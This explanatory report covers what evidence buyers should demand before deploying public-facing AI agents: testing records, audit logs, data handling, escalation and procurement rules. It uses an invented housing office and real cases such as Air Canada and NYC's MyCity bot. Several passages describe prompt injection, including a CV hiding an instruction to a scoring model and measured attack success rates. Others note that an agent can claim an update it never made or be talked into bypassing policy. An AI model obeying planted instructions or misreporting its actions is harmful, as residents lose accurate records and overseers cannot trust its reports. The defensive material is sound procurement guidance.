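# Evidence for buying public-facing AI agents: testing records, audit logs, data handling, human escalation and assurance schemes

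## What an outward-facing agent is and why buyers want proof

An outward-facing agent is an AI system that deals directly with people outside an institution and can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes companies using such agents to handle customer queries, process refunds and recommend products. The ability to act separates an agent from a plain chatbot, which only produces text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. The request covers systems whose actions leave lasting changes outside the system itself and excludes chatbots that do not act on their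 own.

An institution that uses an AI agent to deal with the public usually buys it from a vendor, and has to decide which of the vendor's claims to accept without proof.

### The housing office

What follows uses one invented example, a city housing office that buys an agent to deal with residents. The agent can answer questions about rent, repairs and waiting lists, book appointments with staff, and change a resident's contact details in the tenancy database. It handles about 2,000 conversations a day.

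Suppose a resident writes in with a new phone number. The agent's software combines her message with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and any documents it has looked up, and sends it all to the model. The model returns text, which may be a reply to the resident or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its fields. Here the fields are a tenancy number and the new phone number. The software checks that the agent has permission to make the request, then passes it to the tenancy database, which overwrites the old number and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a sentence telling the resident that the office has her new number. The software logs each step as it happens in an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the agent did, with what authority and for whom.

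A model can write "I have updated your number" even if its call to the database failed or it never made one, and the resident sees only that message. If the city runs the database itself, staff can compare the message with an independent record, which is a record of the same action written by a system that the agent and its operating team do not control.

The three abilities carry different risks. A wrong answer may make a resident miss a deadline. A wrong booking wastes an appointment, but staff can usually fix it the same day. A wrong phone number or address is more serious, because the office may send an eviction notice or a login code to a stranger.

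### Who stands behind the agent

The housing office is the buyer, the institution that buys the agent and offers it to the public (EU law calls it the deployer). The vendor is the company that sells the agent. The model provider is the company whose AI model the agent runs on, and it is often a third firm with no contract with the buyer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

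Each party sees only part of the system. The model provider knows how it trained and tested the model, but not the housing office's appointment rules. The vendor wrote the instructions and connected the tools. The office knows its residents and its legal duties, but it sees only the agent's chat window and whatever the vendor chooses to show. Staufer and colleagues describe this split in a case study of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

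Published documents give buyers little evidence about an agent's safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four products had a safety document written for the agent rather than the model. The researchers warn that buyers risk "false assurance" from documents about the model alone, since much of an agent's safety depends on its tools, its memory and the policies set for it. These figures come from public sources up to the end of 2025 and concern general-purpose products, so the vendor of a housing agent may well hold unpublished test results, which the buyer has to ask for.

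The buyer also tends to answer for the outcome. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Other rules may govern a city office's duties to its residents.

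### Two chatbots that gave wrong answers

A Canadian case had already tested a weaker version of that defence. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt to travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same message linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

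Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. On 14 February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

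The sum was small and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but the case shows buyers why evidence matters. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care to be accurate. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's message. Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Test results might not have changed the outcome, but without them the airline had little to show that it had taken any care.

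The second case is a chatbot that New York City launched in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was built on Microsoft's AI service as part of a larger digital project called MyCity. On 29 March 2024 the investigative newsroom The Markup published *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The bot had wrongly told its reporters that employers could take workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. That same month the city's commissioner for small business had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said "That can't happen to government."

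The city kept the bot online and strengthened its disclaimers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the page now told visitors not to treat the answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the bot, it said they could. In March 2025 the city expanded the bot to cover government services in general. In December the NYC Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which found that the bot's answers were still inaccurate and inconsistent.

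A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city's other systems still get little outside scrutiny. A city law required a new office to assess city agencies' algorithmic tools by June 2026, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). In October the administration proposed a rule that would make private companies disclose automated customer service and offer customers a person to talk to, with penalties from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

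Both these systems could only give answers. If either had been able to take actions, some of its wrong answers would have become wrong database entries.

### Why an ordinary software check falls short

Because of three features of AI agents, a buyer can't rely on trying each function once before paying. That works for ordinary software, where a booking form that works on Monday will also work on Tuesday unless somebody changes the code.

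The same input can produce different outputs because language models generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment, and operators usually leave some randomness in the choice. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) shows that setting this randomness to zero does not fully remove the variation in models that run on a provider's servers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly put the same opinion questions to eight models. A model's answers disagreed with one another 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Opinions probably vary more than answers about office hours, but New York's auditors found the same problem with factual questions. When they asked the MyCity bot about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information; when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also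 changed the response. So did small grammatical errors, and the auditors thought this could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

If the housing office's agent mishandles one conversation in a hundred, a single test conversation has a 99% chance of missing the fault, but the public will encounter it about 20 times a day.

An agent's behaviour can also change after purchase without any action by the buyer. The model provider may replace the model, the vendor may reword the instructions, or someone may edit the web pages the agent draws on. From outside, such a change is hard to distinguish from random variation in its answers. In April 2024 a tenant lawyer asked the MyCity bot whether tenants may withhold rent if the landlord makes no repairs, and it answered no. Reporters from The Markup then sent the same question twice and received two responses very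 different from the first. They suspected that the city was altering the bot, but could not be sure. To settle such questions, a buyer needs a configuration record, which is a dated list of the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources that make up the agent. The buyer also needs this record to know whether earlier test results still apply to the agent in use.

The third difficulty is that strangers can attack an agent in plain language. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that programmers fixed a similar attack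 on databases by making the database treat a visitor's input strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

Measurements so far support him. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant hostile instructions in material that agents would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models tested. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. Still, a rate of 0.5% means one success in every 200 attempts, and anyone can write to a public-facing agent.

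David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use any of the agent's tools, and to limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. At the housing office, the tenancy database could reject changes to any record except the logged-in resident's, whatever the model requests. A buyer can check such a limit far more easily than a model's resistance to persuasion.

### Four kinds of evidence, in five forms

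Buyers ask for four kinds of evidence. Testing records show what the agent did in trials, and audit logs show what it has done since. Data-handling evidence covers where residents' messages go, who can read them and when they are deleted. Evidence on escalation, which means passing a conversation or decision from the agent to a member of staff, should show that the route exists and that somebody responds.

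On any of these matters, the proof can take forms of very different strength.

| Form | What it is | Example at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The vendor's own claim | "Our agent is 95% accurate" |
| Record | An entry made when something happened | The log line for a changed phone number |
| Test | A trial on set tasks with a scoring rule | 200 sample requests, each run ten times |
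| Attestation | An independent accountant's opinion on an organisation's statement about its controls | A SOC 2 report on the vendor's security |
| Certification | An outside body's certificate that a product or organisation meets a named standard | A certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents |

The dispute over MyCity shows how much the first three can differ. The city's technology office stated that the bot was consistently more than 95% accurate. Its record was a weekly production report. The NYC Comptroller's auditors recalculated the rate using the number of questions users had asked instead of the office's count of recorded prompts, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The report for that month listed no inconsistent responses, but the auditors got one in their own test by asking a question twice.

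The office and the auditors also disagreed about the complaint rate. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions. Only 70 users left a rating, and 50 of them were dissatisfied. The office reported this as around 2.25% of all responses, and the auditors as 71% of the users who left a rating. Neither figure is an error rate, because a shopkeeper who does not know the law on tips has no reason to mark a wrong answer as wrong.

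## What institutions ask for before they deploy

A request for evidence can reach a vendor as a questionnaire, a tender question, a contract clause or a government rule. The consequences of not providing the evidence depend on the form of the request. A vendor that ignores a questionnaire may lose the sale, one that breaks a contract clause may lose its payment, and a regulator can fine one that breaks a statute. Documents written specifically for agents are mostly advice. Most of the binding rules come from governments and cover AI in general, so a buyer has to work out how they apply to a system that can change a resident's phone number.

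### Questionnaires and tender questions

Many American universities send vendors the same workbook, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, lets institutions and vendors use it for free. EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced version 4, which added questions on AI and privacy.

The HECVAT, a questionnaire for vendors, has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling such questionnaires. Vendors must answer the AI questions only if their product uses AI or will within 12 months. These questions cover whether the vendor logs the AI's activity in enough detail to investigate an incident, whether it uses customers' messages to adjust its model, and whether a person must approve high-impact actions. A vendor that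 answers "no" must explain what it does instead. The University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier with an AI product.

The cloud industry has a similar questionnaire for AI products, the AI-CAIQ, based on a published list of security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* apply such controls to the buyer. An auditor following them checks whether the buyer monitors configuration, user training and incident logging, and how it assesses outside suppliers, so a buyer that files a vendor's answers without reading them would do badly.

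All these questionnaires collect statements, the weakest form of evidence, but some statements are much easier to check than others. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives weak and strong sample answers side by side. A weak answer about training data is that the model learned from "a massive, diverse dataset curated by OpenAI". A strong answer about risks warns that the AI may invent policy details in draft emails to students and may write poorer summaries for people whose first language is not English. It also lists safeguards, including a mandatory manual review and a phone number for reporting harm. Even the strong answer is only the vendor's claim until someone checks it, which the buyer can do by asking to see the review procedure and calling the number.

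Some buyers require a questionnaire only where they have no other protection. Vendors need to complete the American Civil Liberties Union's *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) only if their product has generative AI that the customer cannot fully turn off. This exempts vendors whose AI is an optional extra, but the vendor of a housing agent would have to complete it because the AI is the product.

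For a city office, the most useful list may be GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI*, from a non-profit that checks the security of cloud products for American state and local governments. It includes questions about change after purchase:

- How and when will the vendor give notice before the model changes, and how large must a change be to trigger a notice?
- Can the customer delay an update or go back to an earlier version?
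- Do the customer's administrators get audit logs?

A vendor that answers these questions precisely has in effect promised to keep a configuration record. The buyer can check this promise later by comparing the notices it received with the dates the record changed.

In a tender, unlike with a questionnaire, vendors compete for the same contract and the buyer scores their answers. The housing office could ask each bidder for a test record on the same 200 sample requests, including the number of runs and every failure. Vendors that have never tested their agent this way will find the question hard to answer, and the office will learn this before it signs. The office should attach the winner's answers to the contract so that it can enforce them.

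### What US federal agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets binding rules for federal agencies through numbered memoranda. These rules apply to vendors only through their contracts with agencies. A city housing office may copy the rules but does not have to follow them.

M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on a person's rights, safety or access to services. Handling requests for public housing, for example, is presumed to be high-impact. Before such a system goes live, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate,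 offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot inspect the model or its code must test by other means, such as sending it queries and studying the outputs, which any buyer of an agent can also do.

Agencies had a year to document these practices and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, time-limited pilots by certifying them, and can waive a requirement in writing if, for instance, it would seriously impede critical work. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the memo gives agencies more discretion than the Biden-era guidance it replaced, which makes consistent practice harder.

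A separate memo issued the same day, M-25-22, covers purchasing. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), orders agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that it has defined. These data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to them, because a vendor that has seen the test data can tune its product to pass. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

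Under the same memo, a contract must permanently prohibit the vendor from training commercial or public AI on the agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly consents. The vendor may collect and keep such data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

The memo is weaker on changes after purchase. Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should "consider" requiring notice of new AI features. M-25-22 also doesn't call for audit logs, so an agency could follow all the memo's binding terms and still be unable to find out what its agent did on a given day.

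A third memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), came out on 11 December 2025. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and requires every large language model that an agency buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that break these two principles. The summary document often includes the model's scores on standard tests. It usually comes from the model's developer, so, as Staufer and colleagues warned, it contains little information about the agent built on that model.

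When the model will deal with the public, agencies may also ask for optional items, including the standing instructions given to the model, the results of bias tests, and any filters or other changes the vendor made on top of someone else's model. A buyer would learn far more about an agent from these than from the four compulsory items. Vought concedes that a vendor reselling another company's model may be unable to supply much without the developer's cooperation. The housing office would have the same difficulty, because its vendor is also a customer of the model provider.

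A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate their own performance and is lenient towards existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extend them. Under the memo, agencies should state in new contracts that the requirements are material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its purchasing staff in a May 2026 letter. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

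The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment* (2025) gives state bodies a method for rating the risks of generative AI. These bodies must also be able to produce a completed privacy assessment on request.

### When an agent is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to both private companies and public bodies, and its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit, and deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble includes housing assistance among these services.

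The housing office's agent is therefore probably not high-risk as long as it only answers questions, books appointments and updates contact details. It would probably become high-risk if the office let it judge who qualifies for a home or rank applicants on the waiting list. A system on the high-risk list is excepted if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming forms by type, and does not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people cannot use this exception. The vendor decides whether the exception applies and has to document its reasoning, so a buyer with a borderline system should ask to see that document.

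The EU AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to produce much of the evidence that buyers want. Vendors will have to draw up technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports, build the system to record events automatically (Article 12), and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European buyer who wants such evidence has to obtain it by contract.

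Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required vendors to design any system that deals directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This duty applies to agents of every risk class, and a buyer can check it by opening the chat window. Knowing that the agent is a machine may lead residents to take more care with its answers, but the notice is not evidence that the answers are right.

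European public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers all other systems. The high-risk version requires the vendor to hand over the technical documentation and instructions with the system, provide for logs and human oversight, and cooperate with audits. The documentation duty matters because the Act mainly gives regulators, not customers, the right to see the technical documentation. The clauses are voluntary, and they are not a complete contract because they leave out price and liability, but a court can enforce them like any other term once both parties have signed them.

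### Advice written for agents

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to undo. They should test whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows policy and calls its tools correctly, as well as checking its answers. They should then launch it gradually and keep monitoring it. Users should know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong.

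Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States have issued stricter joint advice, which the American civilian agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

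One of its scenarios is close to the housing office's case. An organisation whose agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account information adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what the component is allowed to do. The system checks the agent's permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker breaks into the component and, because the agent still relies on the old permission, can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission again at every request.

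The agencies also give advice on each kind of evidence:

- **Testing:** organisations should try to break the agent before launch, and evaluate it with different tools and degrees of autonomy.
- **Logs:** the agent should be unable to write to its own logs, and several independent monitoring systems should compare its reports with the system's records.
- **Data handling:** the agent should have the minimum access it needs, and controls should guard against data leaks.
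- **Human staff:** designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and an agent that is uncertain should stop and pass the matter to a person.

The housing office would have trouble following this advice to the letter, because residents' contact details are personal data and changing them is hard to call "low-risk and non-sensitive". If it read the advice cautiously, the office would either limit the agent to answering questions and making bookings or have staff approve each change. The agencies also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

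### The instruments compared

The table shows which kinds of evidence each instrument covers. The last column includes any staff involvement, whether supervising the agent or dealing with the public.

| Instrument | Issuer and date | Legal force | Testing | Audit logs | Data handling | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECVAT 4 | EDUCAUSE, February 2025 | None, unless a buyer insists | How the vendor validates its model | Yes | Yes | Approval of high-impact actions |
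| M-25-21 | OMB, April 2025 | Binds US federal agencies | Before launch and during use | Not specified | Privacy effects, in the impact assessment | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| M-25-22 | Vought, April 2025 | Binds US federal agencies | Before award and during the contract | Not specified | Limits on training and retention | Only through M-25-21 |
| M-26-04 | Vought, December 2025 | Binds US federal agencies until December 2027 | Model summaries; bias results optional | No | No rules on users' data | A way to report biased or untrue outputs |
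| AI Act, high-risk duties | EU, 2024 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Quality of training and test data | Oversight of the system |
| AI Act, Article 50 | EU, 2024 | Law, since August 2026 | No | No | No | No; notice that it is an AI |
| Model clauses, high-risk version | EU public buyers' network, March 2025 | Voluntary; binding once signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversight of the system |
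| Agentic AI framework | Singapore, January 2026 | Advice | Yes | Monitoring and logging | Limits on access | Approval, and a contact for users |
| *Careful adoption* | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Advice | Yes | Yes, out of the agent's reach | Minimum access | Approval, and stopping when uncertain |

The federal memos cover testing well but include little about logs, although a log is the only way to reconstruct what an agent did in a disputed conversation. The last column has a larger gap, because nearly all its entries concern staff oversight of the system rather than residents' access to staff. The most useful entries for a resident who wants to speak to somebody are Singapore's contact point, which is voluntary, and the appeal in M-25-21, which is available only after a decision. A housing office that wants residents to be able to reach its staff during a conversation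 with the agent will have to write that requirement itself.

### How far practice follows

The best evidence on government purchases comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

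After the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor added a customer service chatbot that nobody had asked for. A buyer in this position may never get the chance to request evidence about the AI, because it was buying something else. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help draft disaster plans and used an existing contract to save time, but under that contract officials could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

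Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, had trouble deciding how to test AI. Some lacked the experts to do so. Staff at Veterans Affairs struggled even to set criteria for choosing between bidders. Maven, a defence programme that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial imagery, found that its early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account. Its later contracts had more precise requirements. Maven also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to a larger purchase, an approach other buyers could copy.

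None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because its improvements did not justify its cost. Staff did not record any lessons from it, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting lessons, and they agreed.

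GAO picked the 13 cases for variety, so they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole, and most do not involve agents that talk to the public. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so they cannot show whether agencies follow it. They do show why the memo's testing rules will be hard to carry out, since agencies need people who know how to test and the rules do not provide them.

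ACA Group, a compliance consultancy, and the National Society of Compliance Professionals (NSCP) surveyed private companies in September 2026, and 261 of the consultancy's clients and the society's members responded. Only 38% said their firm had a formal programme to test or validate AI outputs. Human review was much more common, with 60% of firms doing it continuously and another 26% occasionally. While 81% agreed that their oversight matched the risk, only 51% were confident that they could produce documents to prove it at short notice. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 30% believed their oversight was adequate but were not confident that they could prove it at short notice.

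The respondents were compliance and risk staff at investment firms, such as asset managers, hedge funds and broker-dealers, typically with 11 to 50 employees. Most firms used AI only internally, and just 18% also used it with clients. The 38% is therefore a poor guide to how city offices or large retailers test public-facing agents. It may be too high even for investment firms, since people who join a compliance society or hire a compliance consultant probably take more care than average. ACA Group also sells the kind of help that firms without a testing programme need. The gap between 81% and 51% is more useful to a buyer, because a vendor may also be sincere about its controls but unable to document them.

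Still, 55% of firms in the same survey had tightened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier.

### Small vendors and demands scaled to risk

This paperwork favours large vendors. A big software company has staff to answer questionnaires, while the founder of a five-person company may have to stop working on the product to do it. If every buyer demands all of it, small companies stop bidding, and buyers end up with the best-documented agent, which may not be the one that works best. Long procedures also hurt buyers. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years, by which time what they are buying is no longer innovative.

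Shared forms address part of this objection by reducing duplication. A vendor can prepare one set of HECVAT answers and reuse most of it for many universities. SaltyCloud argues that version 4 also helps smaller vendors because it opens only the sections that fit the product, but SaltyCloud gives no figures on how many have benefited.

The rest of the objection is a reason to ask for less where less can go wrong. In M-25-22, Vought tells purchasing teams to spend time and effort in proportion to a purchase's complexity and risk, and M-26-04 has a short list for every model and a longer one for sensitive uses. The six cyber agencies recommend starting an agent with limited access and extending it as experience grows. The housing office could combine these ideas by tying its demands to what the agent is allowed to do:

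| The agent may | The office asks the vendor for | The office does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | A configuration record, a short test record and written data terms | Tests answers on questions the vendor has not seen |
| Also book appointments | Logs of every booking | Compares a sample with the staff calendar |
| Also change contact details | Repeated tests, including attempts to trick the agent | Keeps an independent record in the tenancy database and has staff approve changes at first |

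A small vendor could start at the first level with a few days' work and produce the rest of the evidence as it moves up. Much of the burden also moves to the office, which is fair because the office, unlike the vendor, knows its residents. Hidden tests require especially little work from a vendor, who only has to provide access, but they take staff time and some expertise on the buyer's side. The GAO cases suggest that many buyers are short of both. Neighbouring cities could share a set of test questions, provided they kept it away from vendors.

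The evidence an institution asks for should depend on what the agent can do, not on the vendor's size. An eviction notice sent to a stranger harms the resident just as much when the agent came from a start-up. A small vendor that cannot show how its agent handles contact details can still sell the office an agent that only answers questions.

Scaling also depends on an honest risk rating, and the people who want to launch an agent have a reason to rate it low. M-25-21 partly addresses this. An official who decides that a use on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. A rating can also go out of date when a system is given new tasks, as New York's MyCity bot was. The housing office should rate its agent again whenever the vendor adds a tool, and keep the tool switched off until the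 matching evidence arrives.

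## Testing records: what was tested, how often and what the numbers support

A vendor that has tested its agent properly can provide a test record showing which configuration it tested, on which tasks, how often, how it scored the results and what failed. A percentage is of little use without this record, because the buyer can't tell whether "Our agent is 95% accurate" refers to last year's version, a list of easy questions or one lucky run.

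### The fields of a test record

If the housing office ran its own test, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration record | Agent release 4.2, with the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources |
| Task set and source | 300 requests picked at random from last year's emails and calls, with personal details changed; the vendor has not seen them |
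| Number of runs | One per request |
| Scoring method | A program compares the final database entry with the correct one; staff check each conversation against the office's rules |
| Failures | Two: a wrong deadline for an appeal, and an appointment on a public holiday; transcripts attached |
| Tester | The city's IT team designed and ran the test; a housing officer reviewed the scores |
| Date | 10 to 14 November |

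Every other entry depends on the configuration record. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* (TAIRC) points out that the model named in a proposal may not be the system people end up using, because a reseller may add filters and an integrator may add a document search. The record therefore has to cover every layer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how to check later that the agent in use is the one in the documents. Records of live runs should include identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval steps, so that the buyer can match them against the configuration record.

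The source of the tasks matters because an agent can do well on questions it has already seen. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), a widely used public task set for customer service, at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent has to handle the request in conversation, using the shop's tools and policy document. Because the tasks are public, they can leak into the agents under test. Princeton University withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test questions, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. The housing office avoids this problem by using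 its own hidden tasks.

τ-bench also has a scoring method that suits agents. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. The wording of the replies doesn't matter otherwise. This is fast and strict, but it depends on the answer key. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report. Princeton's page on the 26 sound tasks, *Benchmark*, describes the faults, which include answer keys that expected the agent to cancel flights the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that obeyed the policy failed those tasks. Where scoring takes judgement, testers often use another language model as the judge, which saves time but adds a second source of error.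 The record should then show how often staff agreed with the judge on a sample.

"Two failures in 300" could mean two clumsy greetings or two residents' addresses sent to strangers, so the buyer needs a description of each failure as well as the count. TAIRC recommends reporting failures by category, along with anything the tester left out. If a vendor's record shows no failures, the buyer should ask how hard the tasks were.

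A buyer can use the tester's name to see who had an interest in the result. TAIRC asks who designed, ran and reviewed the test, and what each person knew about the subject. An outside tester has less reason to favour the product but can still pick the wrong tasks. The buyer can use the test date to look up what has changed since.

### Four separate tests

What to test depends on what the buyer wants to know. In August 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft method for working this out, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The framework has four stages and starts from the organisation's own objectives instead of a ready-made benchmark. It leads to a custom assessment made up of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to what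 the organisation wants to measure. For the housing office, an event might be a batch of simulated phone-number changes, and a block might be how often the agent changed the wrong record. The framework is broad enough to cover any kind of AI, so the office would still have to write the tests itself. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

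A public-facing agent needs at least four tests, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

In tests of **ordinary tasks**, the agent answers questions, books appointments and changes contact details for cooperative residents. The requests should vary in wording as much as residents' messages do. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the sound airline tasks and on general assistant tasks. They reworded every request five ways and found that some models lost much more accuracy than others. New York's auditors found that the MyCity bot was also sensitive to wording.

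**Policy compliance.** An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in τ-bench, an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm can still get full marks, so somebody has to check the whole conversation. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model do this for four rules: make no unauthorised changes, get amounts of money right, verify the customer's identity, and don't let customers persuade the agent to bypass the policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The housing office would test, for example, whether a polite neighbour can get a tenant's new address.

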